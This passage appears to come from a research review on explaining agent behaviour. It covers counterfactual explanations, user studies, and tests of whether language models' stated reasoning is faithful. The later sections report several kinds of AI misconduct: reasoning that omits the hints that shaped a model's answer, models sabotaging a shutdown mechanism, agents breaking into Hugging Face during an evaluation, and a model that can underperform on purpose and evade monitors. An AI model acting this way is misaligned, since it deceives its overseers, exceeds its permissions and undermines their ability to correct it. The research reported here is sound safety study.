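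CEMA then looks for two kinds of cause. It finds purposes by comparing the car's average rewards, such as travel time, in simulations with and without the action. It finds causes in the surroundings by fitting a statistical model that predicts the action from the other vehicles' behaviours, and ranking those behaviours by how strongly they predict it. In one scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down to turn off, and the car changes lanes. When asked why, CEMA answers that changing lanes will decrease the time to the goal, and then that the other vehicle will be slower.

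The ranking follows a psychological theory by Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas, in which people imagine alternatives close to what happened and pick as causes the factors that correlate most strongly with the outcome across those alternatives. CEMA's simulations draw new chance events rather than inferring the actual ones, so they show what usually accompanies a lane change in such a situation, but not whether this particular car would have stayed in its lane if the other vehicle had kept its speed.

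In a survey, 200 people rated explanations from CEMA and the best explanations written by other people. CEMA's scored slightly higher, but the difference was statistically significant only when the survey did not label which explanations came from CEMA. People who answered questions about trust after reading the explanations also reported slightly more trust than those who answered beforehand. This is only weak evidence about CEMA's own effect, because people wrote 25 of the 30 explanations for each scenario.

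*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, in which a language model chooses which alternatives to simulate. The model can remove a vehicle, add one, make one act differently, or check what a vehicle was doing at a given time. It drafts an explanation after each simulation and can continue for up to ten rounds. In one model's account of a lane change like the one above, the car stayed in its lane when the simulator removed the other vehicle or prevented that vehicle's manoeuvre.

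The researchers tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios. AXIS explanations scored 0.23 to 0.64 points higher for correctness on a five-point scale than explanations the same models wrote without a simulator. They improved predictions of the car's goal for four models, but predictions of its next action improved for two and got worse for three.

Another language model, rather than people, gave the scores and made the predictions in this evaluation. For each question, Gyevnár and colleagues counted only the round whose explanation this evaluator had scored highest, while the models without a simulator had a single attempt. Some of the improvement in correctness may therefore come from having several attempts.

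### Dividing an effect among agents

An action can also change an outcome by changing what other agents do next. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou et al., 2024) starts from the total counterfactual effect of an action, which is the difference another action would have made to the outcome of the actual episode. It divides this effect into a part that passes through all the agents' later actions and a part that passes through the state of the environment.

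Suppose that when the delivery robot's battery ran out, a second robot gave up a delivery worth 10 to tow it home. Together they earned −20. If the operator had let the first robot charge before its trip, it would have earned 8 and the second robot 10, a total of 18. The operator's decision not to let it charge therefore reduced the total by 38, with 10 of that lost through the second robot's choice to help and 28 through the failed trip. Better batteries would reduce the loss of 28, but to avoid losing the 10 after a breakdown, an engineer would have to change the rule that makes the second robot abandon its deliveries.

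## Tests with people: whether the explanations improve understanding

Many of the methods described so far came with a user study. In some studies, participants predicted an agent's next action, while in others they only said which explanation they liked. Several of the largest and most recent experiments tested explanations of classifiers or decision aids (systems that recommend a choice to a person) rather than explanations of agents.

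### What the studies measure

| Measure | What people do | Example with the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | say what the agent will do in a new case | Will it charge at level 5? |
| Description | explain in their own words how the agent decides | How does it choose between charging and delivering? |
| Choice of agent | pick the agent that better suits a purpose | Is this robot or the one with the timer better for urgent parcels? |
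| Task performance | do a job with the system's help, or alone afterwards | Schedule a day's deliveries |
| Satisfaction | rate the explanation | How complete was the answer? |
| Trust | say how far they would rely on the agent, or decide whether to | Would you give it a fragile parcel? |

The first measure is simulatability, which is how well someone given an explanation can predict what the agent will do in new cases. People also learn by watching the agent, so the test needs a comparison group that gets no explanation. If people can still see the explanation while they predict, the test may only measure how easily they find the answer in it.

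*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) summarises a widely used set of measures that Robert Hoffman and colleagues proposed in 2018. "Goodness" is an expert's judgement of an explanation before anyone uses it. "Satisfaction" is a user's judgement afterwards of whether it was adequate. A mental model is the user's understanding of how the system works, and Hoffman and colleagues recommend measuring it in more than one way. They hypothesise that good and satisfying explanations lead to good mental models.

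High trust is not a success in itself, so some studies measure overreliance, the share of a system's wrong suggestions that people follow.

### Why people can like an explanation and learn little from it

Satisfaction includes whether an explanation seems understandable, detailed enough, complete and accurate. Users can judge whether an explanation is clear, but they can't judge whether it is complete or accurate unless they know how the agent works. Suppose the robot with the nine o'clock timer charges at level 3, and a program explains that its battery was low. The explanation is clear and fits what the user saw, so it would probably get a high rating. The user wouldn't find out that it was wrong until a morning when the robot charged at level 6.

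People may also learn little from even a good explanation because they skim it. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) discusses earlier research suggesting that users often accept a recommendation and process its explanation only superficially.

People can also give lower ratings to explanations that improve their understanding, because a useful explanation may take effort to read. In one test of COViz, many people gave their lowest ranking to the combination of explanations that had helped them most.

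### Saliency maps, reward bars or both

Anderson and colleagues tested two types of explanation, separately and together, on 124 students who had never taken an AI course. The students watched a reinforcement-learning agent play a simple game the researchers had built. The agent controlled a tank in the middle of a map divided into four quarters. At each step it had to attack one of the objects around it. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its friends were damaged.

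One of the four groups saw only the game. The second saw the game with saliency maps, which showed how much the agent's estimates changed when the researchers altered an object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy. The third saw the game with reward bars, a chart that decomposed the reward for each possible attack into six types. The fourth saw the game with both the maps and the bars.

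Each student worked through the same 14 decisions. For each one, they predicted the agent's target and gave a reason, then saw what the agent did and the explanation for their group. Because they predicted first, they had to apply what they had learned from earlier decisions. At the end they described how the agent worked, and the researchers marked these descriptions.

The group with both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with none (p = 0.005), but neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement. When the researchers combined the two groups that saw reward bars and compared them with the other two, the bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

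Reward bars also helped some students find a flaw in the agent. It predicted large penalties for damage to friends even when it was attacking enemies, because during training it had sometimes attacked friends at random. Only eight students noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to destruction, 10 had seen saliency maps. This is weak evidence that the maps helped, since about half of the students had seen them.

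The predictions were much less encouraging. No group became more accurate over the 14 decisions, and the best group changed from one decision to the next:

- At four decisions, at least 75% of the students without explanations were right, so there was little to explain.
- At three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best.
- At two decisions where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing among four targets.
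- At the three decisions that involved an enemy tank, the groups with reward bars did better than the groups without them.

The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy, but many students expected it to protect its friends from the tanks. None of its six types of reward was for destroying a tank, which probably explains both the agent's behaviour and why the bars helped here.

So the group with both explanations described the agent better but didn't reliably predict it better. The marking scheme may partly explain this. It gave a quarter of the marks for each of four points: that the agent acted consistently, tried to maximise its score, attacked enemies rather than friends, and preferred large, healthy targets. A student could earn up to half the marks with the first two points, which don't reveal which target the agent will choose.

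Correct predictions can mislead too, because people can make them for doubtful reasons. At one decision, a student who saw no explanations correctly predicted which enemy the agent would target, but chose it because it had the lowest health. The designers had listed roughly the opposite, a preference for healthy targets.

Explanations also take effort to use. Students who saw reward bars reported significantly more mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, an earlier report on the same experiment, the group that saw both ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting people ask for an explanation when they need one.

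### "Same as Alice"

The reward bars let people compare actions but didn't single out a foil. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) directly tested whether mentioning a foil helps, using decision trees to explain whole policies rather than single actions.

The agent moved around a maze on a 20 × 20 grid. Participants first memorised the policy of another player, Alice, who goes up in one half of the maze and down in the other, and stays put if something blocks her way. They then saw two kinds of tree. A complete tree ended in an action on every branch. A contrastive tree, e, named an action only where the agent's policy π differed from Alice's policy π_A:

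e(s) = π(s) if π(s) ≠ π_A(s), and "same as Alice" otherwise

Each participant could see a tree while answering eight questions about what the agent would do at a marked position. The researchers varied the size of both trees, giving small ones four or five endpoints and large ones nine or ten.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster answers | Rated easier | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive |
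|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | small | no significant difference | complete | 86% | 80% |
| small | large | complete | complete | 83% | 72% |
| large | large | complete | no significant difference | 90% | 80% |
| large | small | no significant difference | no significant difference | 84% | 92% |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that complete explanations are often better and never worse, as long as they are a reasonable size. "Never worse" is too strong for the last row, where participants were right slightly more often with the smaller contrastive tree. A study with 51 people could easily miss a real difference of that size.

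The likely drawback of the contrastive tree is that people have to remember the foil. "It does the same as the robot beside it, except at level 5" is shorter than a full list of the delivery robot's choices, but it helps only someone who remembers what the other robot does. Nearly all participants could recall Alice's policy halfway through the contrastive questions, but applying it still seems to have taken time.

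This result is only weak evidence against contrastive answers to why-questions. The trees showed what the agent did differently from Alice, but not what caused the difference. The policies were also randomly generated rules, so there was no goal or learned preference to explain. The experiment tested whether a contrast makes a description easier to use by making it shorter, and here it didn't.

A contrast may help more when the task is a comparison. In a 2022 study by Amitai and Amir, cited by Narayanan and colleagues, people chose the better of two trained agents more effectively after seeing where the agents disagreed than after seeing a complete summary of each.

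### Foils aimed at a likely mistake

Buçinca and colleagues tried to predict what people would have chosen themselves and used that as the foil, rather than a policy participants had learned minutes earlier, like Alice's. Their decision aid recommended exercises for fictional people, such as Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Participants picked one of seven exercises for each person.

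The researchers trained two models with the same formula but different weights. One learned from an exercise expert's choices and the other from choices by ordinary people. The expert model's top choice was normally the fact, and the ordinary people's most likely different choice was the foil. For a person x, the program then compared the two exercises:

Δ = w ∘ g(x, fact) − w ∘ g(x, foil)

Here g(x, y) lists how well exercise y suits x in intensity, goals and preferences, w contains the expert model's weights, and ∘ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Positive entries in Δ favour the fact and negative ones favour the foil. This is much like a reward difference explanation. The language model GPT-4 put the result into words. For Natalie, the explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

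The experiment included 628 people. They answered five questions alone, then 14 with the help assigned to their group, then five more alone. The last five measured what they had learned, and the figures below adjust for how well people did on the first five:

| Help with the 14 middle questions | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| none | 32% |
| recommendation with all the reasons for it | 39% |
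| contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
| contrast with the person's own choice | 43% |
| contrast with the predicted choice | 47% |

People who saw the contrast with the predicted choice learned significantly more than those who saw all the reasons for the recommendation (p = 0.02), and their decisions during the middle questions were no less accurate. Their advantage over people who saw a contrast with a random foil was only marginally significant, so some of the benefit may come from any comparison, or from a shorter explanation. The gain over ordinary explanations was also small, less than half a question out of five.

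The comparison with the group that had no help is less reliable, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% only from the groups that had help. This could have made the unassisted group look worse, although adjusting for the first five questions should reduce the problem.

Using a person's own choice as the foil removes the need to predict one, but people who chose first learned no more than those who saw a predicted foil. They also felt less competent, less in control and less connected to the AI. The groups also differed in that people whose first choice matched the recommendation got an ordinary explanation instead of a contrastive one.

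These results show how well people learned to choose exercises, not how well they understood the program. For an agent, a similar method might predict that people will expect the delivery robot to leave at level 5, and then explain why the robot charges instead. The results don't show whether that would help people predict what the robot does at other levels. Buçinca and colleagues also tested people immediately after the lesson, and they say further research needs to find out whether the benefit lasts.

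### Which counterfactual do people want?

Programs that search for counterfactuals usually look for the smallest change. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested this approach in a game about feeding aliens. Novice players picked food and then learned of a different choice that would have given a better result. Players who received the closest alternative did better than those whose alternatives also had to be typical of the program's data. The two groups rated their experience similarly, so a survey alone would not have revealed the difference. The feedback explained a model's predictions rather than an agent's choices.

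Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked people which changes they would accept if a classifier had refused them a loan. In a pilot, 20 people each considered 20 refused applications, with two possible changes for each. They chose the nearer change, by the usual measure of distance, in 63.81% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

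The researchers had selected only pairs in which the usual measure disagreed with a second measure, based on their own estimates of how hard each change would be, so that figure doesn't show how often people prefer the nearest counterfactual in general. Almost two times out of three, people preferred the changes that the second measure ranked as harder. One participant said they would rather move to a government job than ask for a smaller loan.

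Choudhury and colleagues then ran a two-day study with 41 people. They propose that each person has their own view of how hard a change is, and a limit on how large a change they would accept. A model based on these individual views and limits predicted people's choices with 84.37% accuracy. However, an applicant may fully understand an explanation and still reject it because it tells them to earn another degree. The study measures what makes good advice, which matters less to a bystander who only wants to know why a robot charged.

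*From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) found a similar split between explanation and advice in smart homes. In the paper's example, Alice finds the lamp on in a room she wants to keep dark. A causal explanation gives the rule that switched it on, while a counterfactual one describes what would have kept it off. The 17 people in the study liked the simpler language of causal explanations and preferred them when time was short, but they preferred counterfactuals when they wanted to fix a problem.

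A smart home is more like an agent than a loan classifier is, because it responds to events and acts on its surroundings, but its rules are already written down. The program also favours changes the user can control and generally discards those nobody can control, such as different weather. People may therefore have liked its counterfactuals more for their practical advice than for their form.

Choudhury and colleagues also cite two large experiments by Warren and colleagues, with more than 330 people, in which counterfactual explanations improved people's predictions more than causal explanations or no explanation. Improved predictions are better evidence of understanding than a stated preference, but such comparisons are rare. Choudhury and colleagues also cite a 2021 review by Keane and colleagues, which found that only 21% of studies of counterfactual methods tested them on users, and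 7% compared different methods that way.

### Simple games, small groups and borrowed foils

Researchers can reasonably defend using simple games. Anderson and colleagues note that StarCraft II offers roughly 10²⁶ possible actions, and that people watching such games notice different events and miss others. They built their own game so that every student would consider the same decisions, and they accept that their results may not hold for complex games. But this control removes part of the problem, because somebody watching a real agent also has to work out which decision needs explaining.

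A small sample is harder to defend when a study finds no difference. Before their experiment, Buçinca and colleagues calculated that they would need 548 people in five groups for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect. Anderson and colleagues had 124 people in four groups. Narayanan and colleagues needed fewer because each person saw both kinds of explanation, but 51 people is still too few to show that two explanations work equally well. Small studies can still be useful. Comments in the loan pilot suggested the personal limits that the larger study then tested, and a study with only eight students showed that reward bars can expose a flaw in an agent.

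Narayanan and colleagues also excluded 36 of their original 87 participants for failing the practice questions. They argue that people who use such systems for serious work would get more training. That is plausible for engineers, but not for a customer who meets a delivery robot in a corridor. They also expect contrastive explanations to do better when a complete explanation is too large to understand, but their experiment couldn't test this because both trees had to fit on a screen.

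The choice of foil is a more basic problem. Nobody in the maze study had expected the agent to behave like Alice, so participants would not have asked why it didn't follow her policy. The study by Anderson and colleagues was close to a more natural test. Their students predicted every action before seeing it, so each wrong prediction could have served as the foil for the explanation that followed. The results of Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people may not enjoy having their choices corrected, but a test on later decisions would show whether they learned more about the agent.

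## Language-model agents from 2023: their own accounts and tests by intervention

An agent that runs on a language model can explain itself without extra software. When a user asks "why did you do that?", the agent can give a fluent answer, which is easy to mistake for a report of what went on inside it.

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one fragment at a time. It becomes an agent when a program gives it a description of the situation, carries out the action it writes, and adds the result to the text. Many current models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act.

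Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot. At battery level 3, it writes that the trip looks risky and then writes "charge". When a customer asks why, it writes that the battery was low. The same network generates all three pieces of text in the same way. It keeps no record of the rules it applied, like the one MYCIN could print. Its account of an action is therefore more behaviour, and someone still has to find out how the account relates to the action.

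The reasoning can affect the action because the network reads it before writing "charge", whereas the answer to the customer came after the action. The model may produce that answer by finding a plausible cause, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought their shoppers did. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) says such answers are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. It warns that a model may give a coherent but misleading reason because the model tends to agree with the user or makes things up. It also cites evidence that asking a model for explanations can make its predictions worse, so the request may alter the behaviour that the explanation is meant to explain.

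### Causes that the reasoning leaves out

One way to test a model's stated reasoning is to add something to the prompt that could influence its answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) traces this approach to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 gave models prompts with added text suggesting a particular answer. The models' answers shifted significantly towards the suggested one, but their reasoning did not mention the suggestion.

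The test works because the experimenter can run the model with and without the hint. Suppose the robot's model delivers at level 6, but charges at that level when its instructions include the remark "the manager thinks it should charge". The remark caused the change, so if the model's reasoning is only about protecting the battery, it leaves out the cause that a person comparing the two runs would want to know.

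*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) extended the finding to models trained to reason at length before answering. A model sometimes wrote that it saw no hint in the question, although a hint had influenced its answer.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a larger test, checked the reasoning and the final answer separately, because users often see only the answer. It examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of the cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. In 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither, in 0.5% only in the answer, and in the remaining 32% or so in both. Someone who read only the answers would therefore miss the hint's influence in about 67% of cases. For some combinations of model and hint, the acknowledgement appeared only in the reasoning in more than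 90% of cases.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This is partly right, since every explanation leaves out some causes, and the steps a model writes down may have affected its answer. But an account that omits the hint doesn't explain why the model gave this answer rather than the one it gives without the hint.

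Models also make reasoning mistakes that nobody planted. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) studied answers in which a model used an illogical shortcut without acknowledging it. To test whether the models could recognise these shortcuts, they showed each model its own reasoning in a separate conversation and asked it to classify the steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning switched off, marked a step as clearly illogical in all 13 questions where people had confirmed such an error. The weaker Qwen 72B did so in 3 of 10 such questions.

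The researchers take this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors, but the evidence is thin. In 40 of 69 questions, Claude also marked a step as illogical where people had not confirmed an error. And a model that finds a mistake on rereading may not have detected it while writing.

### Asking a model what would have changed its answer

A model's account of its answer is easier to check when it takes the form of a counterfactual. A tester can ask the model to change the input so that its answer would be different, then give it the changed input in a fresh conversation and see whether the answer changes. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used such self-consistency checks on counterfactuals and two other kinds of explanation. Faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset, so a good result on one task was no reason to trust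 the same model's explanations on another. The paper adds that there is no reason to trust free-form explanations more, since they can't be checked this way.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne et al., 2025) found a trade-off between validity and minimality in models' counterfactuals. A counterfactual is valid if the altered input changes the model's answer, and minimal if no smaller change would have been enough. When not asked for the smallest change, models tended to give counterfactuals that were valid but trivial. For example, the delivery robot's model might give the counterfactual that it would have delivered at once with a full battery, a shorter route and no penalty for breakdowns. This is true but doesn't help anyone find the point at which its choice changes. If asked for the smallest change, the model might give "at level 4", which is invalid because it would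 still charge at that level.

To do well, a model would have to predict how it would respond to an altered input before suggesting that input. The models didn't do this unprompted, and telling them to do it in their reasoning didn't significantly improve their results. The paper concludes that these explanations are ineffective at best and could mislead people who rely on them for decisions.

### Predicting the model from its explanation

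A self-explanation may be useful even if it can't locate the exact switching point. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen et al., 2023) proposed judging such explanations by their counterfactual simulatability. A person sees an input, the model's output and its explanation, and then predicts the model's output for a new input. If the explanation gives the person no basis for a prediction, the new input counts as unsimulatable.

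They measure two things. Precision is high if the person's predictions agree with what M actually does:

precision = share of simulatable inputs x′ for which the person's prediction equals M(x′)

An explanation has high generality if it lets the person predict the model on a wide range of inputs. For the delivery robot, "It charges below level 6" does well on both precision and generality. "It charged because the battery was at exactly level 3" may be precise but has almost no generality, since a listener can't use it to predict what the robot would do at level 4.

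This test also needs a comparison without explanations, so *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has people and language models predict the behaviour first without the explanation and then with it.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this comparison into a score and applied it to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They argue that tests with planted hints or reasoning errors will stop working as models improve, because better models make fewer of the mistakes that such tests look for. Their normalised simulatability gain avoids this by measuring what an explanation adds:

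NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 90% with them, the gain is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, which means the explanations removed half of the errors. A gain of 0 means they didn't help, and a negative gain means they made predictions worse.

The test depends heavily on which new inputs are chosen. Mayne and colleagues give an example from Chen's work, in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, giving their weights as 2 grams and 1 gram. Predicting whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill is a poor test, because the predictor would also need to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues instead drew their inputs from seven real datasets, on topics such as heart disease, employees leaving their jobs and moral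 dilemmas. Each pair of cases differed in at most two features. For example, the predictor might see a model's judgement on whether a 45-year-old man has heart disease and have to predict its judgement on a similar but older patient.

Five other language models made the predictions for 7,000 such pairs. Self-explanations helped them predict the behaviour of all 18 models, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%). Larger Qwen 3 models gave more helpful explanations than smaller ones, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size.

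Self-explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The comparison suggests that the explanations are more than stock justifications any model would write for that answer. But a model may not have to introspect to produce them, since training could have given it matching habits of deciding and explaining.

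A correct prediction also doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, as in the example of the robot with the timer. In real datasets, some features tend to change together, so an explanation can name the wrong feature and still lead to correct predictions.

Between 5.8% and 15.1% of the explanations from the ten models listed were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 did nothing and explained its choice as following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The researchers exposed this inconsistency without planting a hint, by testing a second case to which the stated principle also applied.

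In the income task, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to be highly misleading when a person's education changed, and about 1.25 times as likely when the occupation changed, while changes to sex, race and age made no difference. The models seem to have trouble describing how they weigh the features that matter most to the task, rather than mostly hiding social bias.

The 2025 and 2026 results are compatible, because a model may be able to describe roughly which factors influence its answer and still be unable to identify the point at which that answer would change. The 2026 study used yes-or-no judgements, and its predictors were other models, so it doesn't show that an agent's explanation of a long series of actions would help a person predict the next one.

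### Changing one sentence and running the model again

When a model reasons before it acts, an experimenter can also intervene on the reasoning. *Thought Anchors* (2025) and *Thought Branches* (2025) do this by resampling, which means letting the model continue many times from the same point. Suppose the delivery robot's model writes, at level 5, "A breakdown would cost 20", and eventually charges. To find out whether that sentence mattered, one would:

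1. keep everything up to and including the sentence, let the model continue 100 times and count how often it charges;
2. go back to just before the sentence, put a different one in its place and let the model continue another 100 times;
3. compare the two counts.

If the robot charges in 90 of 100 runs with the sentence and 60 of 100 without it, the sentence raised the chance of charging by 0.3. Another sentence, such as "I must protect myself from damage", might seem far more revealing but barely change the count, which would make it a poor explanation of the action.

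We would learn very little from a single rerun, because the model picks its words partly at random and the same prompt can lead to different actions and explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* criticises tests of faithfulness that ignore this. The difference of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.06 with 100 runs on each side, but with only ten the standard error would be about 0.18, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

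Replacing a sentence once may not remove the thought. The model might drop "A breakdown would cost 20" and then write "running dry would be expensive" two lines later, so the counts would barely differ even if the penalty was decisive. *Thought Branches* uses repeated resampling to measure how resilient a sentence is. It also helps if the model writes the replacement, since it may hardly ever produce a sentence like the experimenter's and may react to it in an equally unusual way.

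Hundreds of reruns for every sentence take a lot of computation. *Thought Anchors* also offers a measure based on attention, which is how strongly the network draws on earlier parts of the text as it writes later ones. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) used this measure and found that many of the high-scoring sentences were plans for the next steps or reflections on the reasoning so far, rather than facts or calculations. High attention only suggests that a sentence influenced the later text, because nobody has changed the sentence to see what happens.

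Resampling can show that a sentence affected the action, but finding a cause the model never wrote down requires changing the situation.

### Did the models resist shutdown to survive?

In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Two possible explanations were that the models valued their own survival and that their instructions were ambiguous. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested these explanations in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, using a similar set-up and mainly the model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

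The model had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one, and submit all its answers at the end. The third time it ran the command, it also received a warning that the next use would shut the model down. If it carried on as instructed, it would never submit its answers. The researchers counted the model as compliant only if its next action was to run the command again.

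They first read the model's reasoning. In a version where the instructions said in advance that it must allow a shutdown, every non-compliant run included a statement that the model needed to finish its main task or save its progress. This suggested that it didn't know which of two instructions came first. They then changed the instructions and the situation to test that idea, with 1,000 runs of each version:

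| Version | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| no advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| told that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| the same, and told that it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| original instructions, but shutdown comes after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs of each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that unclear instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive does.

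The strict definition counted harmless actions as resistance, such as some models' attempts to submit their answers early, so the 7% is less alarming than it looks. Even in the second version, the model sometimes failed to run the command because it treated doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown. The clarified instructions therefore also included an instruction to keep running the command, so the rise from 84% to 100% came from two changes whose effects the table can't separate.

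A critic in the discussion below the study raised a more serious objection. Many goals give an agent a reason to avoid being shut down, because it can't achieve them once it is off. The critic thought the models followed this reasoning but gave more weight to an explicit order. The added order could have overridden the motive, so its effect doesn't show that the motive was absent. If somebody told the delivery robot always to deliver at once, it would no longer charge at level 3, but that wouldn't show that it used to charge because its orders were unclear.

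One of the researchers replied that they had never ruled out a general tendency of this kind. He thought a narrower one was enough to explain the results, in which the model avoids a shutdown only because it would interrupt the task it has just received. The critic saw no real difference between the two, since an agent that thinks further ahead would apply the same reasoning to more and more tasks. They largely agree about why the model resisted in this experiment rather than complying, but disagree about what that implies for other situations.

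The last row of the table is the best evidence against survival as a goal in itself, because it removes the conflict with the task while leaving the shutdown in place and adding no order to comply. A model that valued survival for its own sake would have had the same reason to resist after submitting its answers as before. But a mild preference might not show up in this test, and no failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

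The models also may not have taken the threat seriously. In 33% of the non-compliant runs without an advance instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. The figure was 89% for non-compliant runs with an advance instruction, though there were fewer of these. A separate instance of Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the runs, and people checked a sample.

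Palisade found in a follow-up that clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it. Google DeepMind tested Palisade's wording and found it less effective than its own. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Resistance depended on how clear the instruction was and where it appeared. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, where developers usually set the rules. This sensitivity to wording is a risk when looking for an explanation, because a researcher who tries enough variations will probably find one that makes the bad behaviour disappear. Rajamanoharan and Nanda reduced that risk by checking their instructions on two models they had not used when writing them.

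### Reading motives from the record

Investigators can't always rerun the agent. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to an early account in The Decoder, they did it to steal solutions to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then sent two staff members to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. The three investigators had about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the agents' reasoning.

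METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand the program that would score their work, and less to find the answers. This is an inference to the best explanation, and several facts support it. Many of the agents had already concluded that their task was impossible, so a solution would not have been much use to them. They also wrote that the scorer would check how they had obtained their result. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the agents' false expectation can still explain what they did.

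METR had language models label every motive expressed in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven agents expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, so at least 86 expressed both. Some also expressed an interest in open-ended exploration (44 agents) or in helping other agents (21). The claim that one motive mattered more than the other therefore depends on a second classification, of each agent's primary motive. It put about 60% of agents under understanding the scorer and about 30% under finding solutions or records.

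METR says that the two were often hard to tell apart, and that some agents may have wanted the records for other purposes. It also found that many agents had no clear idea of how the break-in would help and only hoped to find something useful. For those agents, the explanation "to understand the scorer" may be more definite than their reasoning was.

The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. The model that made them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was often unreliable and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. It also ran about 5% of those agents. Most of the others ran on an internal research model that METR could not query because OpenAI had withdrawn it. So nobody could tell new copies of that model exactly how the scorer worked and see whether they still joined in. Without such a test, the proposed motive is well supported as a hypothesis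 about what the agents wrote, but less certain as an explanation of why they acted.

METR does give one reason to take the agents' reasoning seriously. The agents seemed to assume that the scorer would not read it, so they are less likely to have written it to impress the scorer. The Decoder reported that, before the inquiry began, METR had called for companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst ones, focusing mainly on the agents' motives and how these arose in training.

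### When the reasoning becomes harder to read

Such an inquiry depends on reasoning that people can follow. On 3 September 2026, eight days after METR published its findings, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone reading a model's reasoning can detect misbehaviour. The model card describes the decrease as "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

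According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes avoided detection while carrying out assigned sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that it hides messages inside ordinary-looking text. The company stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. Still, it concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

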